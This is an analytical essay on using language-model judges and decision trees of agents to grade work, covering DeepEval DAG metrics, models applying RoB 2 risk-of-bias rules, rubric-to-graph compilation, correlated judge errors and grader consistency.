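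The worked example in DeepEval's *Building a DAG Metric* grades the format of a meeting summary. A task node extracts the headings, and a binary node checks that "intro", "body" and "conclusion" are all there. If any heading is missing, the summary scores 0. Otherwise a non-binary node classifies their order, and the summary scores 10 if the order is correct, 4 if two headings are out of place and 2 if all three are. A path can also end in another metric, such as G-Eval, which gives a model one overall instruction and lets it choose the score. This lets a designer use fixed rules for the format and a holistic judgment for the quality of the writing.

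In February 2025 Ip, a co-founder of the company behind DeepEval, called the metric "fully deterministic", meaning that the same input should always give the same score. He reasoned that a model restricted to a few answers has little room to vary, and that the designer fixes the score for each path in advance. The early documentation, Confident AI's *Deep Acyclic Graph*, went further, stating that "the more processing you do, the more deterministic your evaluation gets".

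Only the routing is deterministic. If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the answers at the three nodes of the reflection tree, the score is $g(a_1, a_2, a_3)$, where $g$ is a fixed lookup table. The same answers always give the same score, but an agent may answer differently when it grades the same reflection again. If the agent at node 3 answers yes to a borderline reflection on six runs out of ten, the student gets a 3 six times and a 2 four times. Restricting the agent to two answers does not prevent this, and every extra model call adds another answer that could change. DeepEval's current reference, *DAG (Deep Acyclic Graph)*, now acknowledges that a DAG does not make every evaluation deterministic, because models still answer the task and judgement nodes.

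Fixed routing can also produce the same error every time. The sample code in Ip's post labels both branches of the headings check "False", so a summary with all its headings has no branch to follow. The current version checks each graph before running it and rejects any binary node that does not have exactly one true and one false branch. This kind of check cannot detect whether the designer attached the wrong score to a branch.

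The meeting example could be made more deterministic. Once a model has extracted the headings, a few lines of code could check that all three are present and in order, without further model calls. This approach doesn't work for reflections, because simple code can't decide whether an explanation is detailed.

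## Fixed rules or a model's judgment for combining the answers

In the reflection tree, code turns the agents' answers into a score. A designer could instead give a model the answers and the combining rule and ask it for the score. Code is more predictable, but someone has to write the rule in full, including what to do with an answer such as "no information". A model can follow a looser instruction, such as not to penalize missing detail when the assignment asked for one sentence, and it may detect a case that the designer did not foresee. It may also misapply the rule, or score the text on a general impression while giving little weight to the answers.

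### One set of answers, three scores

Suppose a student writes, "In the demo, binary search found one name in a list of 10,000 after exactly 13 comparisons." The agents answer all three questions. The third now asks whether the reflection is specific and detailed, without assuming that it explains anything. The reflection is about the course (yes), does not explain a concept (no), and is specific (yes).

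| Combining rule | How it treats the answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree path | Stops at the first no, which is at node 2 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | Gives one point for each yes | 2 |
| Veto rule | Gives one point for each yes, but 0 overall if the student explains nothing | 0 |

The sum lets detail make up for a missing explanation. The veto rule suits an assignment whose whole purpose is explanation. If $a_k$ is 1 for a yes to question $k$ and 0 for a no, the three rules are

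$$S_{\text{sum}} = a_1 + a_2 + a_3, \qquad S_{\text{tree}} = a_1 + a_1a_2 + a_1a_2a_3, \qquad S_{\text{veto}} = a_2(a_1 + a_2 + a_3).$$

The tree and the equal-weight sum give the same score whenever every yes comes before every no. They differ on the other four of the eight possible patterns, such as the yes, no, yes above. If a yes to one question always implies a yes to the earlier ones, so that every detailed reflection also explains something, the choice of rule hardly matters. A designer can check this by asking every question on a sample of reflections and counting how many have a yes after a no.

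### Models that apply the RoB 2 rules themselves

RoB 2 is well suited to testing whether models follow a combining rule, because its flowcharts fix the rating for every set of answers. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, a feasibility study, OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered the signalling questions and then applied the decision tree. Researchers can check how well the model applied the tree by running its answers through the official flowchart and comparing the two ratings.

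*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark of 626 RoB 2 assessments from 201 trials, with 22 questions per assessment. A model answers the questions in a domain and rates the domain in the same reply. It then gives an overall rating in response to a later prompt that lists the five domain ratings. The published prompts explain each question but leave out the flowcharts that turn answers into ratings, so the models must already know those rules. A model might do better with the flowcharts in its prompt.

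*Atomic consistency* covers the ten questions that apply only under a condition. For example, one question asks about departures from the intended treatment only if participants or carers may have known who was getting it. The model passes if it answers "not applicable" exactly when the condition fails:

$$\text{Atomic consistency} = \frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n,q} \mathbb{1}\left(\hat{a}_{n,q} = \text{NA} \Leftrightarrow v_{n,q} = 0\right).$$

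Here $N$ is the number of assessments, $Q$ is the set of ten questions, and $\hat{a}_{n,q}$ is the model's answer to question $q$ in assessment $n$. The value $v_{n,q}$ is 1 if the model's earlier answers meet the condition and 0 if they do not. The score does not use expert answers, so a model could misread every trial and still get 100%.

*Domain consistency* is the share of domain ratings that match the rating the flowchart gives for the model's own answers. *Aggregation consistency* is the share of overall ratings that equal the worst of the five domain ratings. *End-to-end consistency* is the share of assessments that pass every check: ten decisions about skipping, five domain ratings and one overall rating. The table shows the results as percentages, with domain consistency in the five middle columns.

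| Model | Atomic | Randomization | Departures from treatment | Missing data | Outcome measurement | Selective reporting | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9 | 95.1 | 58.5 | 87.9 | 97.5 | 99.1 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9 | 93.0 | 50.2 | 90.6 | 97.0 | 88.8 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2 | 88.7 | 55.3 | 88.0 | 85.9 | 78.2 | 29.9 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3 | 80.7 | 48.2 | 81.2 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 23.8 |
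| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 76.5 | 87.4 | 18.9 |
| Baichuan M3 | 94.0 | 89.8 | 35.3 | 84.4 | 89.5 | 63.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 88.1 | 49.3 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 48.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0 | 92.1 | 47.3 | 19.0 | 72.4 | 76.9 | 1.3 |
| Baichuan M2 | 85.9 | 82.9 | 41.6 | 49.9 | 64.7 | 45.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2 | 90.9 | 22.7 | 45.8 | 63.8 | 77.3 | 0.0 |

Aggregation consistency was at least 94% for every model, so taking the worst of five ratings caused little trouble. The domain on departures from treatment had the lowest consistency for eight of the ten models.

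Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall from 98.88% to 45.13% comes from one domain and a strict way of counting. Huang and colleagues describe the fall as errors compounding along the chain, but it could occur without any error passing from one step to the next. The first figure is an average over single questions, while the second counts only assessments that pass all sixteen checks. The model passed all ten skipping checks in 89% of assessments, all five domain checks in 47%, and the overall check in nearly all. If the domains were independent, multiplying their five pass rates would also give 47%. Without the departures domain, the product would be 81%.

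If code applied the flowcharts, every domain check would pass by definition. If code also chose which questions to ask, every skipping check would pass too. The low end-to-end figures are a good reason not to let these models work out the ratings from memory, but they don't measure how often the ratings are correct.

A separate part of the benchmark compares the evidence chosen by models and experts, using 1,048 ratings made with an older version of the tool, for which experts had marked the sentences behind each rating. The overlap is the number of sentences that both the model and the experts chose, divided by the number that either chose. Huang and colleagues call a correct rating with an overlap below 0.8 a "blind guess", and such ratings make up 32% to 48% of the total, depending on the model. That term is too strong, because in one published example about missing data, the model's evidence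 looks more relevant than the experts'. The experts' sentence concerns how many patients to recruit, while the model's sentences mention that the researchers imputed missing data and which participants they analysed. When the overlap was at least 0.8, models still gave the wrong rating 19% to 40% of the time.

Training can bring a model's final ratings closer to those a fixed rule would give. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) also compared models' final ratings with those that the RoB 2 rules gave for the models' own answers. They matched 36% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B, 44% for Qwen2.5-72B and 51% for Llama 3.1 405B. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 89.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct intermediate answers as well as the correct final rating. It still departed from the rules about one time in ten, which would not happen if code applied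 them.

The evidence is mixed on whether a match indicates a correct rating, which would let people check only the mismatches. Among the matching cases, GPT-OSS-120B was right 79% of the time, compared with 67% when it rated all the trials directly. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 53% and 68%. These comparisons are rough because the prompts differed between the two conditions.

### Accuracy when code applies the RoB 2 algorithm

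For eight of the models, Huang and colleagues also compared both kinds of domain rating with expert ratings. Applying the rules in code raised agreement by 20 to 24 percentage points for Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. The gain was about 5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and about 3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose agreement rose from 67.9% to 70.8%. GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 gained less than half a point.

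The gains were largest where the models had trouble following the flowcharts. In the departures domain, code did better for seven of the eight models, usually by more than ten points. In the randomization domain, the direct ratings were slightly better for seven of the eight. Direct ratings can be better because a model that answers one question wrongly may still rate the trial correctly overall, while the flowchart carries the wrong answer through to the rating.

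These comparisons would be strong evidence, since the answers stay the same and only the combining step changes, but another table in the paper contradicts them. Out of 2,769 domain ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the table lists 635 where the direct rating was right and the code's was wrong, and 170 where the reverse was true. That would make direct rating about 17 percentage points more accurate. It would also mean the two ratings differed at least 805 times, whereas the model's domain consistency implies about 343 differences. The two analyses can't both be right if they cover the same ratings.

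Two other studies support using code. *AUTOFOREST* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that extracts data from trial reports and rates their risk of bias. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, domain ratings were correct 61.6% of the time when the model gave them directly, and 70.8% when it answered the signalling questions and code applied the official algorithm to its answers. The direct prompt named the domains but did not list the signalling questions, so some of the 9-point gain may come from the questions rather than the fixed rule.

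*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) made a comparison closer to Huang and colleagues'. The models' answers to the signalling questions matched reviewers' 83.2% of the time on average, but their domain ratings did not always follow from those answers. Deriving the ratings with the RoB 2 algorithm markedly improved ratings in the departures domain and some overall ratings, but made a negligible difference in most other domains. Applying the rule in code seems to help most when the rule is complicated and the model's answers are mostly right.

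Agreement with human raters can be higher on the overall rating than on the domain ratings behind it. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, GPT-5 reached a linearly weighted kappa of 0.78 with human raters on the overall RoB 2 rating, compared with 0.42 to 0.44 for o3-mini and GPT-3.5, but agreement on the outcome measurement domain was about 0.27 to 0.31. When the worst domain decides the overall rating, an error in another domain often doesn't change it. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model rated each domain well.

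### Compiling a rubric into a graph

RoB 2 includes flowcharts for combining answers, but most rubrics state their combining rules in ordinary prose, if at all. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn such a rubric into a program before any model is given the responses to be graded. The compiling model takes the task, the rubric, any reference material and the required output format, and builds a graph from a fixed catalogue of parts. Some nodes judge one criterion each, and others convert a judgment to another form, merge several judgments, or apply a cap or veto.

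Ordinary code then checks the graph for loops, missing inputs, mismatched types and judgments that never reach the final score. If it finds a fault, the model gets a limited number of attempts to fix it. The system accepts the first graph that passes, without human review, and cannot change it afterwards.

A language model judges the criteria, and code combines the judgments in the order set by the graph. Suppose an answer gets 5 for factual accuracy and 4 for completeness but fails a safety check. The code might average the first two scores to 4.5, then cap the result at 2 because of the safety failure. A simple average of all three, with the safety failure counted as 1, would give 3.3. A final step converts the result to the required scale without calling a model.

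The criterion nodes do not receive each other's judgments, and no answer determines which criterion is checked next, so this design is not a decision tree in the strict sense. The study therefore tests fixed combining rules but not routing.

In their most useful experiment, Chen and colleagues used both the graph and a flat weighted rule to combine the same criterion judgments by GPT-OSS-120B. They also had the model give each response one direct score. The responses came from four collections: mixed tasks (BiGGen), answers to questions that invite common falsehoods (UF-TruthfulQA), assistant replies (HelpSteer2) and summaries (SummEval). Each response had a reference score from 1 to 5. The figures are percentages averaged over six runs.

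| Collection | Direct score, exact match | Flat rule, exact match | Graph, exact match | Flat rule, within one point | Graph, within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen | 41.0 | 41.9 | 44.5 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| UF-TruthfulQA | 43.0 | 44.3 | 50.1 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 35.8 | 40.5 | 43.8 | 82.4 | 80.8 |
| SummEval | 24.1 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 85.7 | 86.8 |

The graph's exact match was 0.36 to 5.79 points higher than the flat rule's and 3.51 to 9.25 points higher than direct scoring's. The smallest gain over the flat rule, on SummEval, is less than the graph's standard deviation across runs, which was 0.45 to 0.84 points depending on the collection. The largest was on UF-TruthfulQA, where a language model produced the reference scores, so that gain is weak evidence of agreement with people.

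The flat rule put more scores within one point of the reference on BiGGen and HelpSteer2. On HelpSteer2 it also had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.844 against 0.845) and higher correlations with the reference scores. On SummEval it had the higher Pearson correlation, though direct scoring had higher correlations than either rule.

If exact match improves but correlation doesn't, the graph may mainly be changing where scores are rounded up or down. The comparison can't rule this out, because the graph version includes its own final conversion to the 1-to-5 scale. Testing a flat rule with the same conversion, or with rounding thresholds chosen on a separate sample, would show how much of the gain comes from the caps and other operators.

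The result also depends on the model. On HelpSteer2, Chen and colleagues compared the graph with a prompt in the style of Prometheus, a family of models built to grade against custom rubrics. The graph's exact-match rate was 4.78 percentage points higher with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.25 points higher with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but with GLM-4.7 it was lower, at 36.1% against the prompt's 37.1%. The graph still put more of GLM-4.7's scores within one point of the reference (74.6% against 71.1%) and had a lower mean absolute error, so a teacher who mainly wants to avoid large errors might still prefer it with that model.

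### What fixed rules cannot repair

A fixed rule cannot correct the answers it receives. Chintalapati and colleagues put the RoB 2 flowcharts into code and found that overcautious answers led to overcautious ratings. The strongest models they tested chose "no information" too often, even when the report contained the evidence. Without human corrections, their system rated 101 of 276 trials as high risk, while human raters who saw its suggestions and could change them rated 47 as high risk.

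A rule can also misstate the rubric. Huang and colleagues note that RoB 2 allows a worse overall rating when several domains raise concerns, but their check requires the overall rating to match the worst domain rating. In one published example, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated four domains "some concerns" and the trial as a whole high risk. The model's rating was wrong, because the experts chose "some concerns" overall. But the check also counts that rating as a breach of RoB 2's rules, which may in fact permit it.

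Versions of the RoB 2 questions also differ in when they ask a follow-up question. In Huang and colleagues' prompts, an answer of "no information" about whether the trial caused departures from treatment leads to a question about their effect on the outcome. In Chintalapati and colleagues' list, only "yes" or "probably yes" leads to that question. At least one version must differ from the official tool, and code based on that version would apply the wrong condition to every trial.

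Another published example may contain an error that affects the benchmark's main finding. A model answered that participants and carers knew the treatment, that the trial caused no departures from it, and that the analysis was appropriate. It then rated the domain low risk. Huang and colleagues count this as a violation because their rule gives "some concerns", but the official algorithm appears to give low risk for those answers. If the benchmark's code contains the same error, it caused some of the low figures in the departures domain. However, for seven of eight models, the code's ratings in that domain matched the experts' better than the direct ratings did, so the error may be confined to the example.

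Chen and colleagues' checker, like DeepEval's, would not catch such mistakes. A better test is to run the code on human raters' answers and see whether it returns the scores those raters gave. If the scores often differ, the designer should fix the rule, or find out why the raters depart from it, before blaming the agents.

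## How a wrong answer at one node changes the score

Even with a correct rule, the effect of an agent's mistake on the score depends on where in the tree it occurs. Suppose that each agent in the three-question reflection tree is right with probability $a$, regardless of the reflection and the other agents' answers. A reflection that deserves a 0 needs one right answer to get that score, one that deserves a 1 needs two, and one that deserves a 2 or a 3 needs three. The chances of a correct score are therefore $a$, $a^2$ and $a^3$, or 0.92, 0.85 and 0.78 when $a = 0.92$.

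If each agent is wrong one time in twelve, the tree would match the human score on 80% of reflections, given the invented mix of scores used earlier (5% 0s, 25% 1s, 40% 2s and 30% 3s). On a path of six questions, the chance of getting every answer right falls to 0.61. The end-to-end figures from Huang and colleagues fell in a similar way, but those figures measured rule-following.

### Why the root matters most

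A wrong "no" at the root turns a true 3 into a 0, because the program stops there. If the program instead asked all three questions and counted the yeses, the same slip would give a 2. With $e = 1 - a$, the tree gives a true 3 a 0 with probability $e$, a 1 with probability $ae$ and a 2 with probability $a^2e$. The expected absolute errors are

$$E_{\text{tree}} = 3e + 2ae + a^2e, \qquad E_{\text{count}} = 3e.$$

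At $a = 0.92$, the tree's score is off by 0.45 points on average and the count's by 0.24. Both methods give the correct score 78% of the time, so their exact-match rates are the same. Their QWK would differ because it penalizes squared error, which averages 1.08 for the tree and 0.28 for the count when the correct score is 3.

For low scores the tree does better, since a reflection that deserves a 0 needs only one right answer:

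| True score | Tree, exact match | Count, exact match | Tree, mean absolute error | Count, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 78% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 85% | 79% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 78% | 79% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 78% | 78% | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Invented mix | 80% | 79% | 0.30 | 0.22 |

These figures probably overstate the risk of a wrong answer at the root. An agent is unlikely to judge a long, detailed account of binary search irrelevant to the course, and much more likely to be unsure whether it is detailed enough. For a response whose true score is 3, if the three agents are right with probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.83, the chance of a correct score is still 0.78, but the tree's expected error falls to 0.29, compared with 0.23 for the count.

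### When agents misread the same text

The arithmetic so far treats the agents' mistakes as independent, but they may not be if the agents are built on the same model. For example, if a student explains binary search through an odd analogy about a phone book, the analogy may cause the agent at node 1 to miss the link to the course and the agents at nodes 2 and 3 to find no explanation and no detail.

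The table below covers reflections that should pass both of the first two nodes. Each agent is still wrong 8% of the time. The first figure in each cell is for independent mistakes, and the second is for mistakes with a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no link and 1 means the agents always err together.

| | Node 2 right | Node 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 right | 84.6% → 87.5% | 7.4% → 4.5% |
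| Node 1 wrong | 7.4% → 4.5% | 0.6% → 3.5% |

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) expresses this kind of dependence as the joint rate minus the product of the separate rates. Here the difference is 3.5% minus 0.6%, or 2.9 percentage points. Dividing the difference by $a(1-a)$ gives the correlation.

The tree's scores are more accurate when the agents' mistakes are correlated than when they are independent. Correlated mistakes fall on fewer reflections, and a second mistake does no further harm to a score that the first has already made wrong. To extend the example to three nodes, suppose that all the agents misread 3.3% of reflections together and otherwise err independently. The tree then scores 83% of true 3s correctly instead of 78%, and its expected error on them falls from 0.45 to 0.37. It still gives 8% of them a 0, because a 0 depends only on the root. The count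 loses some of its protection against large errors, as the share of true 3s that it scores 0 rises from 0.05% to 3.3%. Correlation also weakens any check that relies on one agent to expose another's mistake.

Li and colleagues did not report the answers at each node, so the correlation between errors in their tree is unknown. The closest measurement comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which models scored Portuguese school essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli measured how strongly a model's errors on the five competencies were correlated after adjusting for each essay's quality and each model's strictness. For six cheaper models, the median correlation was 0.31 when one call gave all five scores and 0.16 when each competency had its own call. Separate calls therefore seem to make the judgments more independent, but not fully so. This test was exploratory and did not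 use yes/no questions. Human raters' errors were also correlated on two sets of English essays, often more strongly than the models' errors.

Different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not remove the problem.

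The 0.39 in the table is the average error correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found among nine models from seven companies. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ among $k$ judges into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

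For the nine models this gives 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of human annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli's models all answered the same question, while node agents answer different questions about one text, so 0.39 is only a plausible value for a tree.

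### Checking for impossible answers

If the agents answer every question, the program can flag answer patterns that should not occur, such as no-yes-yes. How well this catches an error at the root depends on the true score. The last column assumes that mistakes are independent and that $a = 0.92$.

| True score | Right answers | Answers after a root error alone | Root errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
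| 0 | no, no, no | yes, no, no (looks like a 1) | 7% |
| 1 | yes, no, no | no, no, no (looks like a 0) | 15% |
| 2 | yes, yes, no | no, yes, no (impossible) | 93% |
| 3 | yes, yes, yes | no, yes, yes (impossible) | 99% |

When the true score is 3, the check misses a root error only if both later agents are also wrong, and the probability of that is $0.08^2$, or 0.6%. With the invented mix of scores, the check catches 71% of root errors overall, and most of the errors it misses change the score by a single point.

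The check would flag about 10% of reflections. If a person then scored those correctly, exact match would rise from 80% to 88%. This would require that person's time and three calls per reflection instead of 2.65. Some flags would be false alarms, as with the earlier reflection about 13 comparisons. The check also can't detect a wrong answer at node 3 when the first two answers are yes, because either answer there gives a legitimate pattern.

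Shared misreadings harm this check more than they harmed the scores. In the correlated example above, the check catches 59% of root errors on true 3s instead of 99%, because the later agents often repeat the root agent's mistake.

A simpler safeguard is to have a person read every reflection that the tree scores 0. With these numbers, the tree would give a 0 to 12% of reflections, and more than 60% of those would deserve a higher score because true 0s are so rare. Correcting them would also raise exact match to 88%, without extra model calls, and would work just as well if the agents shared the same misreading. A more accurate root agent would leave fewer 0s to read.

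### Repeating the question or changing the model

The designer could ask the root question three times and take the majority answer. If the runs' errors were independent, root accuracy would rise from 92% to 98%, and the expected error on a reflection whose true score is 3 would fall from 0.45 to 0.28. Repeating the question only after a "no" would take fewer calls, adding less than a quarter of a call per reflection on average.

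The gain depends on how many mistakes vary from run to run. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) explains that taking the most common answer removes random variation, but makes an error look more certain when the most common answer is wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured this with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions that they reworded, reordered or translated. About 60% of wrong answers came from questions on which the model was highly consistent, and in 78% of those cases it gave the same wrong answer every time. Nearly half of all the errors would therefore have remained however many times the model was run. If half of the root agent's errors were like this, three runs would raise its accuracy only to about 95.5%.

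In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority vote of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than a single run would be expected to.

Another option is to use a stronger model at the root. When all three agents have an accuracy of 0.92, an extra percentage point of accuracy at the root reduces the expected error for a response with a true score of 3 about three times as much as an extra point at node 3. This benefit comes from the higher accuracy, and a different model does not necessarily provide a useful second opinion.

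Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested second opinions. Their first judge was usually Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's most confident errors on criteria with ordered levels and looked at how three ordinary language models had judged the same cases. Those models gave the same wrong level in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of this overlap.

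Rao and Callison-Burch then calculated what would happen if only Jev's uncertain verdicts went to another model. This never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when they chose the cut-off for uncertainty after seeing the correct answers. In the main test, the best cut-off gained 2.0 points on yes/no criteria for health advice and lost 0.4 on those for chemistry answers. The method saved money because most cases never reached the more expensive model.

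### Softening the veto

Instead of preventing root errors, a designer can make them less costly. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose discounting a criterion when the one it depends on fails, rather than cancelling it. Suppose that each criterion keeps a share $\lambda$ of its credit in that case. In a chain of questions, with $p_i$ as the agent's answer at node $i$ (1 for yes, 0 for no, or a probability), the adjusted credit is

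$$q_i = p_i\,\big(q_{i-1} + (1 - q_{i-1})\lambda\big), \qquad q_1 = p_1.$$

With yes/no answers, the formula gives the same score as the tree when $\lambda = 0$ and the same score as the count when $\lambda = 1$. For the answers no, yes, yes and $\lambda = 0.2$, the credits are 0, 0.2 and 0.36, for a total of 0.56. The tree would give 0 and the count 2. The drawback is that a detailed account of the cafeteria menu, for which the first "no" is correct, would also get 0.56, since the formula can't distinguish a mistaken "no" from a correct one.

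Lv and colleagues used such scores as rewards for training two small language models. For one of them, the average result on three benchmarks was 66.4 with a plain weighted sum, 64.0 when a failed criterion cancelled the ones below it, and 72.6 with discounting. The three methods ranked in the same order for the other model. These results measure the trained models' performance, not the accuracy of the grading. In a smaller check against human labels, discounting kept 65% of the credit that responses had earned on dependent criteria, while cancelling kept 23%. This suggests that cancelling is harmful when the judges make mistakes, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

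### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A person could read only the reflections an agent seems unsure about, for example because its answers vary between runs. The more closely an agent's doubt tracks its errors, the better this works. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer shows more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence doesn't help tell them apart. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, report 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement between repeated answers to maths and science questions. For Jev's stated confidence, Rao and Callison-Burch found 0.57 to 0.70 on six sets of criteria with ordered levels, and 0.49 on a seventh, which covered essays by learners of English.

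A teacher who reads only the doubtful cases would therefore miss many mistakes, especially in student writing if the essay result is typical. The teacher should also read a random sample of the confident cases to at least estimate how many errors get through.

### Finding the node at fault

None of these remedies corrects an agent that is consistently too strict. Correcting it requires comparing its answers with human answers. Sunkavalli tested a similar correction for whole-essay scores, using human-scored essays to adjust each model's strictness. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the typical error (root mean square) fell from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays, and to 160 with a hundred. A small sample removed much of the steady bias, but most of the error remained. For a node, the designer would count false yeses and false noes separately, then revise the question or its examples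 and test again on new reflections.

The final scores alone are a poor guide to which node needs this work. In the invented mix, exact match is 80% both when all three agents have an accuracy of 0.92 and when their accuracies are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.75. Every node needs improvement in the first tree, but only the node with an accuracy of 0.75 does in the second. Wang and colleagues argue that splitting grading into checkpoints makes it possible to isolate errors, but someone has to know the right answer at each checkpoint to do so.

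A full table of human scores against model scores helps a little in finding which node was answered wrongly. If a human gave a 3 and the tree gave a 0, the root agent must have answered no. But a human who scored on a general impression may never have answered the root question, and a lower human score doesn't show how that person would have answered the nodes after their first no. In a tree where several paths lead to the same score, two wrong answers can also cancel out and produce the correct score.

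The direct solution is to have people answer every node question for a sample of reflections, including questions the tree would have skipped. With 100 labels and an accuracy near 0.92, the margin of error is about five percentage points, which is small enough to identify a node with an accuracy of 0.75 but too large to distinguish 0.92 from 0.95. A random sample of 100 would also contain only about five reflections for which "no" is the correct answer at the root, so the designer should add more of these.

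## What consistency means and how steady a single model is

In work on grading, "consistent" can mean four things. A grader may be repeatable, giving an item the same score each time it runs. It may hold similar items to the same standard, so that two equally detailed reflections get the same score. Its agreement with human raters may stay steady across weeks, topics or groups of students. Or it may agree with human raters overall.

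A grader can have the first three and completely lack the fourth. Suppose a programming mistake reverses the reflection scale, so that an otherwise perfect grader scores every 0 as a 3, every 1 as a 2, every 2 as a 1 and every 3 as a 0. It gives the same scores on every run and treats equal reflections equally, and its exact match is 0% in week 10, the same as in week 1.

A model can score consistently and still grade poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 short responses from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B repeated its score exactly on 97.3% of the responses, but its scores correlated only weakly (0.275) with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5 7B repeated its score less often (92.3%) and was somewhat more accurate. The human raters agreed closely with one another, so noise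 in their scores can't explain why the models' scores differed from theirs.

Taking the median of repeated scores doesn't correct a tendency to grade too severely or too leniently. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026), a study of answers about music, found that one prompting method was still too severe and another too lenient after the median was taken.

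A model can also agree with people on average while its individual scores change from run to run, as *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) points out. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) gives an example from tests in which one model compares the answers of two others. An unchanged rerun altered about a fifth of the verdicts, but similar numbers moved in each direction, so the overall comparison stayed stable. That may be good enough for ranking two models, but a student gets only one score, and an error in another student's favour doesn't make up for an error against them.

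### What a tree of agents could improve

| Kind of consistency | How to test it | How a tree could help |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on a rerun | Grade the same reflections several times | Clearer questions leave less to interpretation |
| Same standard for similar items | Compare scores for reflections of matched quality | Every reflection faces the same questions, and code combines the answers in the same way |
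| Level agreement across weeks, topics or groups | Calculate agreement separately for each | Questions that don't depend on the topic may keep the standard from shifting |
| Agreement with human raters | Compare scores with human scores | Agents may answer small questions more accurately |

A decision tree can improve consistency most directly by holding every reflection to the same standard. A single grader told to reward "highly detailed" reflections could give weight to worked examples in one and to length in another. A tree with fixed routing can't change the weights in this way. But the agent at node 3 may still judge detail more strictly for one topic than for another, and that difference would affect the score.

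Agreement can also drift for reasons unrelated to the rubric. Li and colleagues compared agreement from week to week, but the model itself may change over longer periods. Sunkavalli found that moving to a newer version in the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Node agents built on that model would be exposed to the same change. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five shifts in that study, and a teacher could rescore a fixed set of reflections in the same way.

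A decision tree is steadier than a single grader only if its questions are clearer than the level descriptions they replace. How often two runs agree depends largely on where the doubt lies. If a reflection is on the border between a 2 and a 3, a single grader and the agent at node 3 have nearly the same decision to make. If each chooses the higher score 80% of the time, two runs agree 68% of the time under either arrangement. If there is the same doubt at node 2 as well, two runs of the tree agree only 48% of the time, though a single grader's scores would presumably also vary among three levels.

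### How steady models are on yes/no items

On clear questions, a single model can already be so consistent that there is very little room for improvement. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, used Claude Opus 4.5 to check written answers against yes/no criteria, grading each criterion independently. Across five runs on the same 30 answers, the model gave the same grade every time on 99.2% of 510 rubric items, and the average kappa between runs was 0.983. On a separate sample of 200 gradings, its kappa with human graders was 0.88.

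*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests whether agents improve with experience, reports a similar result for a cheaper model. A grading agent built on DeepSeek V4 Flash graded a fixed set of submissions in three fresh sessions and gave 553 of 556 checklist items (99.46%) the same label each time. It agreed with human labels less often, on 96.86% of a separate sample of 732 items.

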